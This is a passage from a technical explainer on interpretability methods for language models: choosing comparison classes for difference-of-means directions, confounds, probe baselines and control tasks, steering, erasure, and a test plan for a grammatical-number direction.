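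*The Assistant Axis* (2026) finds a direction for a chatbot's default personality by taking the model's average hidden state when it acts as its default assistant and subtracting the average over many characters it can play. Traits such as "transparent" and "grounded" are at the assistant's end of this axis, and "enigmatic" and "dramatic" are at the other. At the middle layer of each of three models, the axis was within 45 degrees of the characters' first principal component, so it is close to the direction along which they vary most. But a different set of characters, such as one made up mostly of accountants and librarians, would probably have given a different axis.

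### Random examples

Comparison with random examples became popular through work on image classifiers. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained a linear classifier to separate images of a concept, such as stripes, from random images. They called the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary a concept activation vector. They measured how often a small step along that direction raised the network's score for a class such as "zebra".

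A random comparison class works even for concepts with no opposite, but it introduces noise because each new random sample gives a different direction. Kim and colleagues typically repeated the training 500 times with different random images and kept only concepts with consistent effects. With difference of means, the directions from two runs differ by the gap between the averages of their random samples, which shrinks as the samples grow.

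Larger samples don't remove systematic differences between the classes. Kim and colleagues built a vector for "CEO" and used it to rank pictures of stripes. The top three were all pinstripes. They suggest this may relate to the suits and ties that CEOs wear. Photographs of CEOs differ from random photographs in both clothing and occupation, so both contribute to the vector. For finer distinctions, they also trained classifiers to distinguish one concept from others, such as brown hair from black hair, or stripes from dots and mesh. An image's score then indicates which concept it resembles more.

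Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, applied a similar idea to language models. They treat each hidden state as

x = αf + b + noise,

where f is the feature, α is its strength, and b is an offset that all texts share. Averaging over the target texts removes most of the noise but leaves b. Subtracting the average of general training text removes b as well.

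Before the offset was subtracted, the vectors for fantasy, science fiction and sports in GPT-2 XL had their largest dot products with the same five tokens, including "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". After subtraction, the top tokens for fantasy included "enchanted" and "magical", while those for sports included "victorious" and "cheering". Using a class average on its own therefore still compares the class with the zero vector, which is far from any normal hidden state.

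When GPT-2 Small continued toxic comments, steering it along the direction from general text to loving text made the continuations less toxic and more positive than using the direction from "Hate" to "Love". The target also changed, from the single word "Love" to a dataset of loving texts, so this doesn't show that general text is a better comparison class than hate. GPT-3.5 wrote the loving texts, so the direction may also include some of its style. Another direction, toward non-toxic comments, reduced toxicity without making the text much more positive.

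### Positive, negative and neutral

Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?*, varied the comparison class. They took sentences that people had rated from negative to positive and used a sentence-embedding model to turn each one into a vector. They counted sentences more than one standard deviation from the average rating as positive or negative, and the rest as neutral. They then computed three directions: negative to positive, negative to neutral, and neutral to positive.

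All three directions would be the same if the neutral average lay on the line between the averages of the other two classes. It lay somewhat to one side, so the directions were similar but not identical. The three averages therefore form a triangle, and the individual sentences form a curved band, which is the banana in the paper's title. Lyngbaek and colleagues suggest that neutral sentences have some content of their own besides a lack of sentiment. The offset could also come from a confound, for example if neutral sentences tend to cover different topics.

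They also emphasise that the negative-to-positive direction was more similar to each of the other two directions than those were to each other. This is true of any triangle, because the step from negative to positive is the sum of the steps from negative to neutral and from neutral to positive, so its direction always lies between theirs. We can work out where the neutral sentences are only from the sizes of the angles.

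The sentiment direction depended much less on the kind of text. A direction computed from literary texts, including Danish hymns, had a correlation of 0.66 with people's ratings of Facebook posts, compared with 0.68 for a direction computed from the posts themselves. We would expect this when both classes come from the same source, because whatever is typical of hymns appears in both averages and cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

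### Black against white, or mine against yours

The target class stayed the same in the cases so far, but the Othello model mentioned earlier shows what can happen when the same examples are divided into different classes. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained this small network on lists of moves, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, while the best non-linear probe was wrong 1.7% of the time. They concluded that if the network represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

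In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg probed the same network but relabelled the discs as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). The table shows the accuracy of their probes.

| Probe | First layer | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Non-linear: black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
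| Linear: mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

The algebra explains why the first probe did so badly. Suppose the network uses two numbers to represent a disc. The first is +1 if the disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours". The second is +1 if Black moves next and −1 if White does.

| | Black to move | White to move |
|---|---|---|
| Black disc | mine (1, 1) | yours (−1, −1) |
| White disc | yours (−1, 1) | mine (1, −1) |

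Black and white discs both average (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero, even though the network has the information needed to work out the colour. No other linear method would succeed either, because a straight line can put at most three of the four cases on the correct side. A non-linear probe can multiply the two numbers, which gives +1 for every black disc and −1 for every white one.

If we used only positions in which Black is about to move, black minus white would be (2, 0), the same as mine minus yours. The resulting linear probe would be accurate on those positions, and we would probably call it a colour probe, but it would get every disc wrong when White was about to move.

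Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network uses their directions. They changed a disc's owner by adding a direction to the hidden states, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Adding the direction reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about the same as the 0.12 achieved by the more complicated non-linear method. They describe the original choice of labels as an example of "projecting our preconceptions". The rules treat the two players symmetrically, so which moves are legal depends only on which discs belong to the player moving and which to the opponent, even though colour seems a natural way to label the discs to someone looking at a board.

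### What one pair leaves open

A single pair of words also fits several ways of dividing up the examples. Nguyen and Leng point out that the step from "king" to "queen" could stand for male to female, words starting with "k" to words starting with "q", or one playing card to the card below it. Since the pair differs in all three ways, we can't tell which difference the vector between the two words represents without looking at other pairs.

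| Pair | Male to female | "K" to "q" | One card lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| king, queen | yes | yes | yes |
| man, woman | yes | no | no |
| kit, quit | no | yes | no |
| ten, nine | no | no | yes |

Adding "man" and "woman" to the first pair shifts the average towards gender, while adding "ten" and "nine" instead shifts it towards card rank.

We can estimate how many pairs we need. Suppose that each pair's difference is the gender direction plus one accidental difference of the same length, and that all of these directions are perpendicular to each other. With one pair, the estimated direction is 45 degrees away from the gender direction. Averaging over ten pairs shrinks the accidental part and reduces the error to about 18 degrees, and averaging over 100 pairs reduces it to about 6.

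This only works if the incidental differences vary from pair to pair. If we used "actor" and "actress", "host" and "hostess", and "waiter" and "waitress", the ending "-ess" would be part of every difference, and adding more such pairs would still leave the direction 45 degrees off. The choice of gender seed words has the same effect on a larger scale.

Agreement between pairs is not a reliable sign of a good direction. Braun measures agreement as the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the overall direction. In the example, the "-ess" pairs would score a perfect 1 and ten varied pairs only 0.74, even though the "-ess" pairs give the worse direction.

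### Hot dogs and cold dogs

*Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026) studies how to design such comparisons for whole prompts. The main example compares the prompts "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was" in Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters. Tuomi subtracts one prompt's final hidden state from the other's at each layer, then takes the dot product of the difference with every token's unembedding vector. At layer 20, the highest-scoring tokens for hot minus cold include "delicious" and "flavor", and those for cold minus hot include "grooming" and "Paw". Each prompt alone gives a less clear result, because words like "not" and "more" score highest for both.

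The result gets much worse when the second prompt begins with "the" instead of "The": "sold" and "more" move to the top, and the best food token drops from rank 3 to rank 12. This follows from the algebra at the start of this section, since the new comparison adds the difference between "The cold dog was" and "the cold dog was". Tuomi measured the effect of the capital letter using the hot dog prompt and found a difference of length about 40 at layer 20, compared with about 68 for the whole food contrast.

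Capital letters don't usually matter this much. The problem is that the first token of a prompt has an exceptionally large hidden state, about 20 times as long as the others at layer 8, so any difference there has a large effect. Tuomi gives three rules for avoiding such problems:

- **Start both prompts with the same few words.** With "My grandmother said that" in front, a food token ranks first.
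- **Read both prompts at the same token.** Tuomi compared sentences about reading a novel and watching a lecture. When both ended in "dull", the difference was about the novel and the lecture. When one ended in "boring" instead, word endings such as "-ly" and "-ers" dominated until the last few layers.
- **Choose prompts with the same likely next token.** After "The capital of Japan" and "The currency of Japan", the model predicts "is" in both cases, and the difference consists of words about places and money. One token later, the predictions differ, and the difference consists of possible answers, such as "Tokyo" and "yen".

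The third rule depends on what we want to know. If we are interested in the model's answer, we want the next tokens to differ.

Tuomi also tried a much looser comparison class, the average of 100 English sentences of the same length as the target prompt. With this average, food words appeared only in the later layers, whereas they were already visible at layer 8 with the matched prompt.

### Several baselines for one target

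Even a well-matched pair, such as "hot dog" and "cold dog", can differ in several ways. Hot dogs are edible, they are not pets, and "hot" suggests a higher temperature than "cold". One remedy is to compare "hot dog" with "cold dog", "angry dog", "old dog", "pet dog" and "stray dog", then average the five differences. In Pythia-1.4B, averaging raised the highest-ranked food token at the word "dog" from rank 17 to rank 3.

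The five directions had cosine similarities of 0.72 to 0.84 with one another, or angles of about 33 to 44 degrees. All five share "hot dog" as an endpoint, and directions that share an endpoint have a similarity of about 0.5 even when the endpoints are random vectors, as in the earlier triangle example. The higher values here show that the other dogs are closer to one another than to "hot dog". Tuomi takes these values as a sign that the food direction is stable, but they are weaker evidence of this than a comparison with zero would suggest.

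Averaging also can't remove what the baselines share. All five are live animals, so the average still combines being food with not being an animal. To separate the two, Tuomi added a third class, objects such as rocks and chairs. Edible things minus objects gave one direction, and pets minus objects gave another. The difference between the original two prompts had large components along both of these and along a temperature direction.

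Tuomi then moved the "cold dog" state towards "hot dog" along each direction separately. For steering at layer 20, the table shows the probability of food words as a share of the combined probability of food and animal words.

| Change | Share going to food |
|---|---|
| More edible | 3% |
| Less like a pet | 1% |
| Hotter | 0% |
| More edible and less like a pet | 98% |

The model apparently treats the dog as food only when both changes are made, and temperature has no effect. This result comes from one pair of prompts in one model, and the edible and pet directions are not fully independent. Still, it shows that a direction from a simple two-way comparison can combine two features that have little effect separately.

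### Confounds in larger datasets

With hundreds of examples, we can't inspect every difference by hand. According to *AutoLexSteer* (2026), positive and negative prompts often differ in length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and how they frame the task. A direction may reflect any of these differences instead of the intended concept.

Sometimes the definition of the classes guarantees a confound. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) considers a task in which a model decides whether one sentence contradicts another or follows from it. A researcher might look for a "reasoning" direction by subtracting failures from successes on the contradictory pairs. But on those pairs, the model nearly always succeeds by answering "contradiction" and fails by answering "entailment", so the direction mostly represents a preference for one answer.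 Including equal numbers of successes and failures for each correct answer would help cancel that preference.

The people who produce the examples can also be a confound. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) computed emotion directions in a speech model from recordings of ten speakers. About a third of the apparent similarity between different emotions came from using the same speakers for both. Even with different speakers, the "angry" direction was almost as similar to the "surprised" direction (0.60) as to a second "angry" direction (0.65).

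Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, measured the effect of a confound by introducing one on purpose. They took ten concepts and built two datasets of the same size, one with a natural mixture of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single topic. They computed each direction by subtracting the average of all classes from the target's average. With the skewed data, this direction mostly pointed towards the topic, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the topic direction. Its steering score fell by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306.

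Their remedy uses the spread of the comparison classes as well as their averages. It keeps only the part of the steering vector that lies along directions in which the target's examples spread further from the overall average than the other classes' examples do. Since the other classes also vary in topic, this removes most of the topic component without topic labels. The vector's similarity to the topic direction fell to 0.07, and the score with skewed data rose to 0.543, compared with 0.583 when the topic direction was removed explicitly. However, the method can't separate the concept from a confound that occurs only in the target class.

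A more direct solution is to choose negative examples that share the likely confounds. In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) had a language model write negative examples that resemble the positive ones on the surface but lack the suspected concept. One concept they tested was references to JSON, a common data format. If the negatives were random text, a direction could separate texts about JSON from them just by detecting code. Their harder negatives include code that handles data structures without mentioning JSON, so detecting code is no longer enough.

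## How can the meaning of a direction be tested?

Suppose a probe separates plural nouns from singular ones with 97% accuracy. The classes may still differ in a confound, as in the previous section. The probe may also have memorised the labels, which researchers check for using baselines. Finally, the model may not use the information that the probe found, which researchers check for using interventions.

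### Labels that mean nothing

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can learn meaningless labels. They used ELMo, a 2018 model whose word vectors depend on the sentence, and a task that sorts words into 45 grammatical categories. For the control task, they gave each word a random category that stayed the same in every sentence, so a probe could succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

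| Probe | Real categories | Random categories | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Non-linear, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The non-linear probe is barely better at the real task but much better at memorising, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

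*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks remove ambiguity, whereas a real word like "run" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the model had random weights, so this accuracy depends on the hidden states as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still recommends the method and treats high selectivity as a sign that the model encodes the property. That conclusion is too strong for a direction between two classes. If most of the plural nouns were animals, a probe that detected animals would also be highly selective, because random labels are unrelated to animals. Testing on nouns that were not in the training data also guards against memorising, but it doesn't rule out this confusion between plurals and animals either.

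### Surface information and random directions

A better baseline than chance uses the information available without looking inside the model. In the August 2026 study of conflicting instructions by Balp-Straffon and colleagues, such a baseline reached 80% on Llama-3.1-8B, while the best probe reached 97%. With shuffled labels, the probe fell to about 50%. The hidden states therefore add 17 points over the baseline, rather than the 47 suggested by a comparison with chance.

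Even 17 points may overstate the advantage over the baseline. Suppose a model always writes plain text when one instruction asks for plain text and the other for JSON. It then follows the system prompt only when the system prompt asks for plain text. To predict this, a classifier needs the combination of conflict and placement, but the baseline weighted the two separately. Adding the combinations to the baseline would make the comparison fairer.

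Random directions are another baseline, since any two classes differ a little along most directions. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) compared questions about real and invented things in Gemma 2-2B. The two classes were 6.9 times as far apart along one of the paper's detection directions as along the average of 2,000 random ones. The direction is therefore unusual, but a direction for a confound could pass the same test.

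### The exclusive-or puzzle

The exclusive-or of two features is true when exactly one of them is true. Linear probes on Llama-2-13B can recover exclusive-ors that seem useless to the model, such as whether a statement starts with "Alice:" rather than "Bob:" or contains "not", but doesn't do both. As with disc colour in the Othello example, no linear probe could recover such a combination from the two features alone, so Llama-2-13B must have another direction that tracks it.

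This can keep a direction from transferring to new data. For example, suppose the first entry of a hidden state is number (+1 for plural, -1 for singular), the second is part of speech (+1 for nouns, -1 for verbs), and the third is their product. The third entry is then positive for plural nouns and singular verbs, the forms that end in "-s".

| | Singular | Plural |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | dog (−1, 1, −1) | dogs (1, 1, 1) |
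| Verb | sees (−1, −1, 1) | see (1, −1, −1) |

If we compute a plural direction from nouns alone, we get (2, 0, 2), which classifies every noun correctly. But "see" and "sees" both score 0. Better-matched noun pairs wouldn't help, because number and the product are identical among nouns, so the training data would have to include verbs. The same problem arises with any property that stays constant in training, such as language or topic, if the model also represents its combination with number.

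In practice, probes often do transfer, probably because the combinations are weaker than the features themselves. If the third entry were only ±0.5, the direction would be (2, 0, 1), and "see" and "sees" would correctly score +1.5 and −1.5. If it were ±2, both verbs would be misclassified. The truth probes that did not work on negated statements failed this way, since their second direction tracked the combination of truth and negation.

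A model might represent such combinations because they arise without having to be learned. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) proves that a wide enough layer of random neurons makes "both a and b" linearly readable for every pair of features, with a small error, as long as few features are active at once. Four neurons can illustrate the idea. Each adds or subtracts two features and outputs zero if the result is negative.

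| a, b | a + b | −a − b | a − b | b − a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A linear probe can read the exclusive-or by adding the last two columns, although nobody designed the neurons to compute it. *Compressed Computation* (2025) suggests that linear probes can read any logical combination of features this way, with some error, if the features are sparse and their directions are random enough.

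Chance is probably not the full explanation for Llama-2-13B, because an experiment that shuffled the model's weights gave evidence against this. The model may instead compute one feature slightly differently when another is present, for instance because the two share neurons. A probe could also pool weak signals from many useful features that happen to correlate with the combination. Or the model may compute some combinations because they are useful, which would make sense for negation. Nobody has settled how much each explanation contributes.

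Hänni and colleagues also distinguish weak from strong linear representation. A feature is weakly represented if a flat boundary separates the classes, however narrowly, and strongly represented if a linear score is close to 1 whenever the feature is present and close to 0 whenever it is absent. Later layers can reliably combine strongly represented features but not always weakly represented ones, so it helps to report both accuracy and the width of the gap between the classes.

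### Other contrasts and third classes

Before intervening, we can test the direction on a different contrast for the same feature. If a direction computed from "dog" and "dogs" represents plurality, it should also separate "mouse" from "mice". Success would show that the direction doesn't represent only the "-s" ending, though it could still reflect a confound that both sets of nouns share. Failure is harder to interpret, since the model might have separate plural features for regular and irregular nouns.

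We could also compute a second direction from the new contrast and compare it with the first. It is safer to compare what the two directions do than to measure the angle between them, which can be misleading. Braun built steering vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. Cosine similarities between vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet vectors from the different prompt types mostly succeeded and failed on the same behaviours.

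The next test is to score a third class. Galeone and colleagues found one component of Gemma 2-2B that perfectly separated invented things from real ones. It also separated obscure real things from well-known ones, with an AUC of 0.993. AUC is the probability that a random member of one class scores higher than a random member of the other. The component therefore seems to track how familiar something is, not just whether it exists, which comparing only invented and real things could not have shown. A third class that scores in the middle would be less informative, for the reasons given earlier about fish, mammals and birds.

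### Side effects and steering

Steering along a plural direction should not change tense, gender or topic. Sadeghi and Becker measure such side effects by steering a model on 200 neutral sentences and calculating how much its next-word probabilities change. They then compare directions at the same level of change, so that no direction looks better because it disturbs the model more. An average over neutral text can still miss a specific side effect. For example, if few of the sentences mention people, a change in gender would barely affect the average.

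We also have to read the model's output. In one setting, Balp-Straffon and colleagues appeared to double compliance with the system prompt, to 27.6%, but 98.3% of the responses were repetition loops.

Random directions are also a good control for steering. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards answering "I don't know" to factual questions. Among wrong answers that the models gave inconsistently, abstentions rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. Random directions with the same side effects on neutral text raised them by 7, 9 and 1 points. Most of the effect was therefore specific to the direction, but on the second model nearly a third of it could have come from any disturbance.

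Successful steering shows that pushing activations along the direction is enough to change the output, but not that the direction represents the intended feature. For example, adding the unembedding vector of "are" minus that of "is" to the final hidden state would make the model write "are" more often without changing how it represents the noun. To test whether a direction represents number, we should also check whether steering changes "it" to "they" later in the text.

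### Erasure

Unlike steering, which adds something, erasure removes information to test what the model can no longer do. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection, which repeatedly trains a linear probe and removes the information it uses. The BERT experiment used this method to obtain its number subspace.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that removing a single direction based on the class means hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method. It attributes the further effects of the extra rounds to the loss of dimensions, not to the removal of more gender information. So if a model gets worse at agreement after many rounds, the loss of dimensions could be the cause.

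*LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average. It also gives the smallest change that achieves this. In the earlier example with number and commonness, the change is

(x₁, x₂) → (x₁, x₂) − (x₁ − 0.8x₂)(1, 0) = (0.8x₂, x₂).

The method measures the noun's number with the separating direction, (1, −0.8), and removes it along the translation direction, (1, 0). Setting the first entry to 0 instead, which gives (0, x₂), would also remove part of the information about commonness. According to *MidSteer* (2026), setting an entry to 0 is best when the entries are uncorrelated and each has mean 0 and variance 1.

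Information about a feature can remain even when the two classes have equal averages. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that non-linear predictors may still recover the feature, as the non-linear probe did with disc colour in the Othello example. A language model is also non-linear, so it might recover information that a linear probe cannot.

If erasing grammatical number harms agreement much more than erasing an unrelated difference of the same size, the model was probably relying on number. If agreement doesn't change, the model may not use number, or may get it from another word or layer. *LEACE* also describes a procedure that erases a feature at every layer, which rules out some of these other sources.

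### Perfect detection, failed steering

Galeone and colleagues tested whether a direction that detects invented things could also stop a model from making up answers about them. They gave Gemma 2-2B 50 questions like "What is the capital of Norlandia?" and 50 about real things. From layer 5 on, a linear probe separated the two sets with an AUC of 1.000. The difference of means also separated them perfectly, but adding it made the model refuse less often and invent more answers.

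A second detection direction, built from unembedding vectors, worked better. It contrasts cautious opening words like "Unfortunately" with confident ones like "The", and adding it reduced made-up answers from about 70% to 40%. The two detection directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.11.

They then compared these with a refusal direction, also built from opening words. Its similarity to the second detection direction was 0.12, and ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across four models. They interpret this small positive value as a stable sign of the gap between detecting and acting, but the choice of words may explain much of it. Both directions promote "I" and suppress "The", while one promotes "It" and the other suppresses it. If all the unembedding vectors were equally long and perpendicular, these three shared words alone would give a similarity of 0.11.

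On a harder set of 30 invented facts, the model refused 13% of the time without steering and 60% when steered with the detection direction rotated 15 degrees towards refusal. In a smaller test, steering with the unrotated direction produced 17 refusals out of 20 and the rotated one produced 18, so the benefit of the rotation is unclear.

The difference of means may have failed partly because its two classes differ in the question, whereas a refusal is a kind of answer. Sadeghi and Becker's "unknown" direction, which did make models abstain, came from the models' own responses, and 68–92% of the examples in its target class were abstentions. Contrasting refusals with answers to the same questions would be a fairer test of whether a direction can work for detection but not for steering.

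Other results show that a direction can separate classes well but steer poorly, even when the classes are more suitable. For truthfulness, Sadeghi and Becker's best probe had only 21–64% of the steering effect of the difference of means at the same level of side effects. For sentiment, it steered about as well as the difference of means. Balp-Straffon and colleagues tried to make Llama-3.1-8B follow the system prompt in four kinds of conflict. Without steering, it did so 13.2% of the time. The direction that best separated the outcomes raised this only to 15.6%. An average of four logistic regression directions, one for each kind of conflict, raised it to 53.0%, counting only coherent responses.

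That average may not be a pure direction for obeying the system. In the conflicts over JSON and verb tense, it worked when one of the two instructions came from the system but not when the other did, as we would expect if the vector promoted a particular format and tense. In the other two conflicts, it worked whichever instruction came from the system, which is better evidence that it affects obedience.

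### Predicting unreliable steering

Braun looked for warning signs in Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 36 datasets of two-choice questions about behaviours such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. Each steering vector was the difference of means over 250 pairs, and Braun tested it on 500 other questions. Most vectors moved answers in the intended direction on average, but about a third of all answers moved the wrong way, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% between datasets.

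Steering had larger effects and moved fewer answers the wrong way when the differences within the training pairs agreed more closely, by the measure described in the previous section. The same was true when the class averages were further apart along the steering vector, relative to the standard deviation within a class. A low value on either measure looks like a useful warning that steering may be unreliable, but raising agreement doesn't necessarily improve steering. When Braun added instructions or examples to the training prompts, the differences agreed more closely, but the resulting vectors steered no better overall. All 36 comparisons used the same model and layer.

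### Making the claim specific

The claim "Language models represent number linearly" is hard to refute, because a failure in one model or one set of nouns can always count as an exception. In their September 2026 survey, Lee and colleagues propose that anyone making such a claim must specify the model, the location within it, the definition of the feature, the dataset, and whether the claim is about formation or use. Formation means that a linear function of the hidden states predicts the feature with no more than a stated error. Use means that a specified intervention on those states changes the output as a change in the feature would.

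This makes results much easier to compare. But an exclusive-or that arises by accident can still meet the standard for formation, so the formation part of a claim remains fairly weak. The feature definition should also name the comparison class, since "plural rather than singular" and "plural rather than any other word" can have different directions.

### A test plan for a plural direction

For example, we could test the claim that one direction at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B represents whether an English noun is singular or plural in a fixed set of short sentences. We could compute the direction as a difference of means from several hundred noun pairs on varied topics, decide in advance what counts as success, and run these tests on other nouns.

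| Test | Outcome | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the probe with a classifier that sees only spelling | No better | Spelling may explain the accuracy |
| | Clearly better | The hidden states add something, possibly a confound |
| Score "mouse" and "mice", then verbs | Works on both | A shared number feature is plausible |
| | Works only on nouns | Nouns and verbs may have separate features, or an exclusive-or interferes |
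| | Fails on "mice" | The direction may track "-s" |
| Score "sheep" where nothing reveals its number | Near singular | Plural may be the marked value, or the model assumes singular |
| | Halfway | The model may be undecided, or the contrast may be symmetric |
| | Off the line between the classes | One direction misses part of the difference |
| Steer, and check tense, gender and topic | They change | The direction mixes number with something else |
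| | They stay the same | The direction is more specific to number |
| Steer singular subjects, with random directions as a control | "Are" and "they" replace "is" and "it" | The direction can control number |
| | Only the verb changes | The direction may just promote a verb form |
| | No more effect than random | Number may be readable here without being controllable this way |
| Erase the difference with LEACE | Agreement falls to chance | The model relies on this information |
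| | Only plural subjects get the wrong verb | The model may default to singular |
| | No change | The model ignores this information or finds it elsewhere |

If steering worked but erasure had no effect, the model might be using another word to tell singular from plural, such as "these" in "these dogs". To check, we could repeat the erasure on sentences that begin with "the", which is the same for singular and plural nouns. We could then erase the direction at every word and layer.
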